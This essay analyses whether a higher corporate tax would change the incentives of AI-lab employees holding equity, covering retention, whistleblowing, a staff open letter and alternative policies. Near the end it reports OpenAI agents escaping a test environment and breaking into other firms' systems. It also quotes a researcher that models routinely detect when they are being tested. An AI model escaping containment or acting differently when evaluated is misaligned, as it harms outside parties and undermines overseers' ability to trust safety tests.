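A rise in the corporate tax rate from 21 to 35 per cent would reduce the value of an engineer's Anthropic stock from $40 million to about $33 million. Her original stake is slightly below the company's average of nearly $44 million per employee, which Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) also gives. The tax can slow the AI race by influencing staff only if having $7 million less changes what people like her do at work.

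With a smaller stake, she would gain less from further growth, since a 10 per cent rise in the share price would add $3.3 million to her wealth instead of $4 million. But she would also be poorer, so each extra dollar would matter more to her, and she might wait longer before she felt rich enough to resign or argue with her managers.

Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly money loses its value to her as she gets richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ. If nearly all her wealth is in the stock and the tax removes a fraction τ of it, the value she places on a given percentage rise in the share price is multiplied by:

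(1 − τ)^(1 − γ)

If γ is 0, a dollar is always worth the same to her, and the 18 per cent cut weakens her interest in a higher price by 18 per cent. If γ is 1, each halving of her wealth hurts her equally, so the two effects cancel and the tax changes nothing. If γ is 2, her interest in a higher price grows by about 22 per cent. Economists commonly use values of 1 or more for ordinary households, which would make the tax useless or slightly counterproductive. But γ is closer to 0 for someone who means to give most of her stock to charity.

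She may instead have a particular sum in mind. If she plans to leave once she has $40 million, and the share price grows by 20 per cent a year, the tax delays her departure by about 13 months. If she wants only $10 million, she has well over that both before and after the tax. The second case may be more common at Anthropic. Estimates by Hill, the marketplace for private-company shares, in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* imply that about 3,400 of the company's 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million each. Anyone who starts with more than about $12.2 million still has over $10 million after the tax.

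### Effort and risk

One engineer can hardly move the share price. If her work adds $15 million to Anthropic's value, her $40 million stake rises by $400, or by $329 after the tax. That $71 difference seems unlikely to decide whether she works through a weekend.

Research on ordinary companies partly supports this. Oyer and Schaefer (2005), in *Why do some firms give stock options to all employees?*, collected data on the options companies granted to middle managers. They used simple models to test three possible reasons for grants of the size they observed: to motivate staff, to attract the right recruits and to keep staff from leaving. They rejected motivation and found the grants consistent with the other two.

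They explain the effect on recruitment by saying that options appeal most to people who are optimistic about the company. At an AI lab, those people may also be the most eager to build the next model. A tax would not make current staff less enthusiastic, though smaller grants might attract fewer enthusiasts in future.

In *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, Hochberg and Lindsey (2010) found more support for the idea that options motivate employees. They measured how much employees below executive rank stood to gain from a higher share price, and compared this with the company's later operating performance. Because success may lead a company to grant more options, they used a statistical method designed to isolate the effect of the options on performance. Companies whose employees had stronger incentives performed better afterwards. The effect was concentrated in companies that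 had fewer employees, had more room to grow per employee, and granted options broadly.

The importance of broad grants suggests that colleagues put pressure on one another. An engineer who gains only $400 from her own extra work may still resent a colleague whose caution delays a launch, because the delay affects everyone's stock. Cutting stakes by a fifth would leave that common interest in the price in place, so the pressure would probably continue. Anthropic has plenty of expected growth per employee, though with 5,300 people it is no longer small. But better operating performance does not necessarily mean racing, and neither paper tested whether employees with equity took less care.

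Most research on whether equity encourages risk concerns executives. *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) relied on the fact that many companies set chief executives' grants in cycles of several years, which makes the timing of a large increase partly arbitrary. It found that a 10 per cent increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8 to 4.2 per cent, largely because the company borrowed more. *Stock options and managerial incentives for risk taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) studied an American accounting change that made options less attractive to companies. Companies cut option grants sharply, but the study found little evidence that they then chose safer investments or financing.

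An engineer cannot decide how much her company borrows, and a volatile share price is a different danger from a model that harms the public. The argument that options encourage risk-taking also applies poorly to most of Anthropic's staff. Options have this effect when the share price is near the exercise price, because the holder gains from a rise and loses little from a fall. Most of Anthropic's options have exercise prices so low that the options gain and lose almost as much value as shares do.

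Founders, unlike other staff, own enough of the company for one decision to noticeably affect their wealth. Greg Brockman's stake of almost $30 billion is about 3.5 per cent of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation, so a decision that added $15 million to the valuation would add more than $500,000 to his stake. He had invested none of his own money, according to Newsday (2026).

In court in May 2026, Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Brockman about a line from his 2017 personal journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Molo also asked why Brockman had not donated most of his earnings to OpenAI's nonprofit. Brockman answered that his financial interests still came second to the mission, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

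The journal is better evidence than most testimony about motives, because Brockman wrote it privately and before there was a lawsuit. It shows that he was thinking about great wealth two years before OpenAI gave him a stake. It doesn't show that he made any decision because of it, and a lawyer for the other side chose which line to read out. He may have kept the money because he wants the wealth or the influence that comes with a large holding, or because he feels that he earned it. He reached the goal in his journal long ago and has kept working, so something else now drives him. A 35 per cent corporate rate would leave him with nearly $25 billion, so it seems unlikely to change his mind about a release.

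### Staying and speaking

Unvested equity gives staff a clear reason to stay. According to IBTimes UK, Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told CNN that Anthropic had seen very little attrition and that staff understood what they could lose by leaving. His business profits from interest in such shares, and people also stay in jobs they enjoy. But employees can calculate what they would forfeit, which for many is several years' salary.

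A tax that falls on every lab does little to weaken the incentive to stay that unvested stock creates. Suppose an engineer has $4 million of unvested stock at Anthropic, and OpenAI offers her $3 million of its stock. The tax reduces these to about $3.3 million and $2.5 million, so Anthropic's package is still larger. In *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?*, Oyer (2004) made the related argument that equity helps companies keep staff partly because its value tends to rise and fall with what rivals are offering, so a fall in the whole industry's value reduces both.

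The tax matters more to someone choosing between money and something else. If the same engineer wants to leave for a university or a government institute, the tax reduces the value of the stock she would forfeit from $4 million to $3.3 million. That is enough to make her leave if she values the move at $3.5 million, but at $3 million she would stay either way. For a recruit with offers of $5 million and $4 million from two labs, the tax narrows the gap from $1 million to about $820,000. If the lower offer comes from the lab with better safety practices, and she would give up $900,000 to work there, the tax changes her decision.

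Such decisions may affect the labs as well as the recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says other companies become much more interested in that practice once a few candidates have done so. He is describing his own company's influence and gives no figures, but the effect is plausible when labs compete for a small number of researchers. It would be stronger if pay differed less between labs.

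A smaller stake also reduces what employees would lose by speaking out, but only in proportion to the cut in the stake. If the engineer expects a public warning to lower Anthropic's share price by 1 per cent, she would expect to lose $400,000 without the tax and $329,000 with it. If she faced a contract like OpenAI's old exit papers and a 10 per cent chance of losing her whole stake, her expected loss would fall from $4 million to $3.3 million. Neither reduction is likely to lead many people to speak out. Removing the threat from the contract would reduce the second loss to zero.

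Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months at the company and two months before his first stock would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

The size of his grant is not public. If, for example, he had received $2 million of RSUs at the May 2026 price of $58.90, vesting evenly over four years, staying two more months would have given him about 4,200 shares, worth some $350,000 at the offering price. Staying the full four years would have given him about $2.8 million at that price. An employee who cared only about money would have stayed at least the two months, so his departure is evidence that concern about the technology can outweigh unvested stock.

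He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which complicates his case. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI were focused on beating each other. By making it, he risked lowering the value of the equity he kept. But that equity may also have made him financially secure enough to give up the rest. If so, a large stake in one lab helped him warn about the whole industry, and a tax on AI profits would have made that harder.

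Coxon gives more weight to rivalry than to pay. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead a company to cut corners. He also said it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. Axios notes that other researchers who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. This is consistent with equity delaying departures, but people who have worked somewhere for years usually have vested stock whatever their reason for leaving.

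### Acting together

A tax would do least to weaken collective pressure. At the offering price, Anthropic's options and RSUs were worth about $231 billion. If employees expected a board decision to halve the share price, they would stand to lose about $115 billion together, or nearly $22 million each on average, without the tax and about $95 billion, or $18 million each, with it. Either loss would be more than enough to persuade an employee to sign a letter that all her colleagues were signing.

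Staff have also jointly supported the option of slowing down. On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research might soon become automated and accelerate beyond human control, and asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) includes the full text. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from that day, has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Amodei and Coxon both signed.

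Many of these people presumably held equity worth millions, so a large stake does not prevent someone from publicly supporting preparations for a slowdown. thezvi also reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the headcounts on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
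| Google and its DeepMind lab | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's signing rate was about five times as high as Google's. If equity in a fast-growing lab made people unwilling to support a slowdown, Anthropic's rate should probably have been lower, because Google's share price depends on many businesses besides AI. But Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and its chief executive and several co-founders signed, which made signing safe for everyone else. The rates are also rough because they rely on LinkedIn headcounts.

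The signers gave up nothing by signing the letter. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. The article quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had spoken to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause". Although OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the early list, signed anonymously. Some may have signed before they knew their employer would approve, and others may have wanted to avoid outside attention.

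A slowdown across all the labs can serve a shareholder's interests, because the leaders keep their lead and may spend less on computing power. An employee at Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore sign the letter out of self-interest or out of fear of the technology. Signatures would distinguish the two motives only if the letter called for something that would cost the signers money, such as delaying their own company's next model whatever its rivals did.

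In November 2023, about 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, which fitted both their financial interests and their loyalty. The gap between that figure and the 3.3 per cent who signed in 2026 may not show that money mobilises people better than worry about safety, because the circumstances also differed. The staff in 2023 thought their company might collapse within days, and colleagues pressed one another to sign. The signers in 2026 asked a government to prepare for a danger that many of their colleagues may have considered distant.

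### Rivals and the leaders who call for a slower race

Many of the people who signed in July attributed the race to pressure from rivals. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do.

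A profits tax changes the size of the rewards more than their order. Suppose Anthropic's staff expect a share to be worth $100 if both leading labs race, $95 if both slow down and $60 if Anthropic slows down alone. An 18 per cent tax reduces those values to about $82, $78 and $49, so slowing down alone costs $33 a share instead of $40. That would change the decision of a lab whose leaders would give up $35 a share for the extra safety, but not of one whose leaders would give up only $20. Leaders who believe that a less careful rival would win and cause a disaster also have a reason to keep racing that the tax does not affect.

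About two months before Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that labs in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the first. He argued that a coordinated approach would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

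The political scientist Dave Karpf is suspicious of the timing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had recorded two consecutive profitable quarters and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes reactions to the essay ranging from calling it a marketing ploy before the offering to saying its plan does not go nearly far enough.

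The marketing explanation has a weakness, because investors were paying for growth, and a chief executive who tells them that his products should improve more slowly gives them a reason to pay less. But Amodei risked little if he thought the later steps were unlikely, and President Trump soon rejected a slowdown. A reputation for caution may also help Anthropic win business customers and recruits. Amodei could sincerely fear the technology and still prefer remedies that suit his company, so we can learn little from the essay about how much his stake of about $20 billion matters to him.

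Anthropic's next actions fit both accounts, because a company that cared only about its share price would keep releasing models, and so would one that believed it could make the industry safer only by leading it. Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, later in September, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not unilaterally limit the pace of development, plans to have its AI systems help build their successors, and expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Amodei wrote in November that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. He acknowledged that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and said that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

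OpenAI did briefly slow down alone. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reports. The company may have feared another accident, but it also had a financial reason to pause, because lawsuits or lost customers would have hurt its valuation. Altman himself reportedly took no stake in OpenAI's restructuring, yet Axios describes him as a leading proponent of AI acceleration. His case suggests that a leader can favour speed without a large shareholding, though he may still have felt pressure from investors and staff who had one.

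### More direct measures than a profits tax

A tax on profits makes the engineer poorer and also reduces her reward for growth, so its two effects on her can cancel out. Other measures could change what she stands to gain, or what she can safely say, without making her poorer. The table applies several of them to her $40 million of stock, before personal taxes.

| Measure | Her wealth | Her gain if the share price rises by 10% | Main effect |
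|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $4 million | — |
| Corporate tax rate of 35% | $33 million | $3.3 million | Slightly weakens all financial motives |
| Limit of $10 million on holdings, with the rest sold | $40 million, three-quarters of it in cash | $1 million | Makes the share price matter much less |
| Longer holding period | $40 million | $4 million, available later | Makes short-term gains matter less |
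| Bonus of $2 million tied to safety | Up to $42 million | $4 million | Rewards caution directly |
| Protected speech | $40 million | $4 million | Removes the threat of punishment for speaking |

Of these measures, a limit on holdings reduces financial pressure the most. The engineer keeps her wealth, so she can afford to resign, but she gains only a quarter as much when the share price rises. Employees can partly achieve the same effect by selling stock. Under Anthropic's rules for the first two opportunities, she could sell up to 45 per cent of hers. If she sold the full amount, her gain when the price rose 10 per cent would fall to $2.2 million, a much bigger change than the tax makes.

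But a limit also reduces what she would lose if an accident ruined the company, from $40 million to $10 million. The limit would be hard to apply to founders, who would have to sell nearly all their equity. A lab that adopted it alone might lose recruits to rivals that offered unlimited gains, so the law would probably need to require it of every lab.

Longer holding periods would make short-term rises in the share price less valuable to staff. If they could not sell for five years, a launch that raised the price this month but led to a scandal next year would do them no good. Research on chief executives suggests that timing matters. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) found that companies' investment in research grew more slowly when more of the chief executive's equity was about to vest, apparently because executives wanted better short-term results. The study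 measured investment rather than safety, and most engineers have less influence over either than a chief executive does.

The disadvantage of longer holding periods is that staff stay exposed to the share price for longer and have less cash to live on if they want to object. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's two-year rule already had a similar effect, as many employees who sold in October 2025 were cashing out for the first time since ChatGPT's launch almost three years earlier. Longer holding periods also help only if the harm becomes visible before they end and lowers the company's share price.

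Pay tied to safety would reward caution directly, but someone would have to measure that caution. The bonus would also have to be large to compete with the engineer's stock, since a 5 per cent rise in the share price would gain her $2 million. It could encourage staff to hide incidents or to train models to pass the tests. Coxon told Axios that it was "just a daily fact" that models detect when they are being tested, which makes a good test result weaker evidence that a model is safe. Outside evaluators with the access that Amodei proposes could judge how carefully people worked as well as how the models scored. The bonus would be more credible if those evaluators, rather than the company, decided whether staff had earned it.

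Protecting speech would cost the least and best addresses the threat in OpenAI's old exit papers. It reduces the chance of punishment rather than the size of the stake, so it would help an employee with $40 million as much as one with $400,000. A law could forbid companies to cancel a person's equity or exclude her from a share sale because she criticised them. It could also cover former employees and warnings to the public, which existing rules largely leave out. An employee might still keep quiet to protect the value of her shares, her friendships or her next job, and if she did speak, her warning would slow the lab only if someone with power over it heeded her.

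Unlike these measures, a profits tax reaches founders and outside investors as well as staff, applies without the labs' consent, and raises money that a government could spend on safety. A levy on exceptional profits would also reduce the reward for the most extreme success much more than it reduced ordinary gains. But if the aim is to let an engineer argue for a delay, selling most of her stock would relieve more of the financial pressure on her than an 18 per cent tax would, and legal protection would let her explain her reasons publicly.
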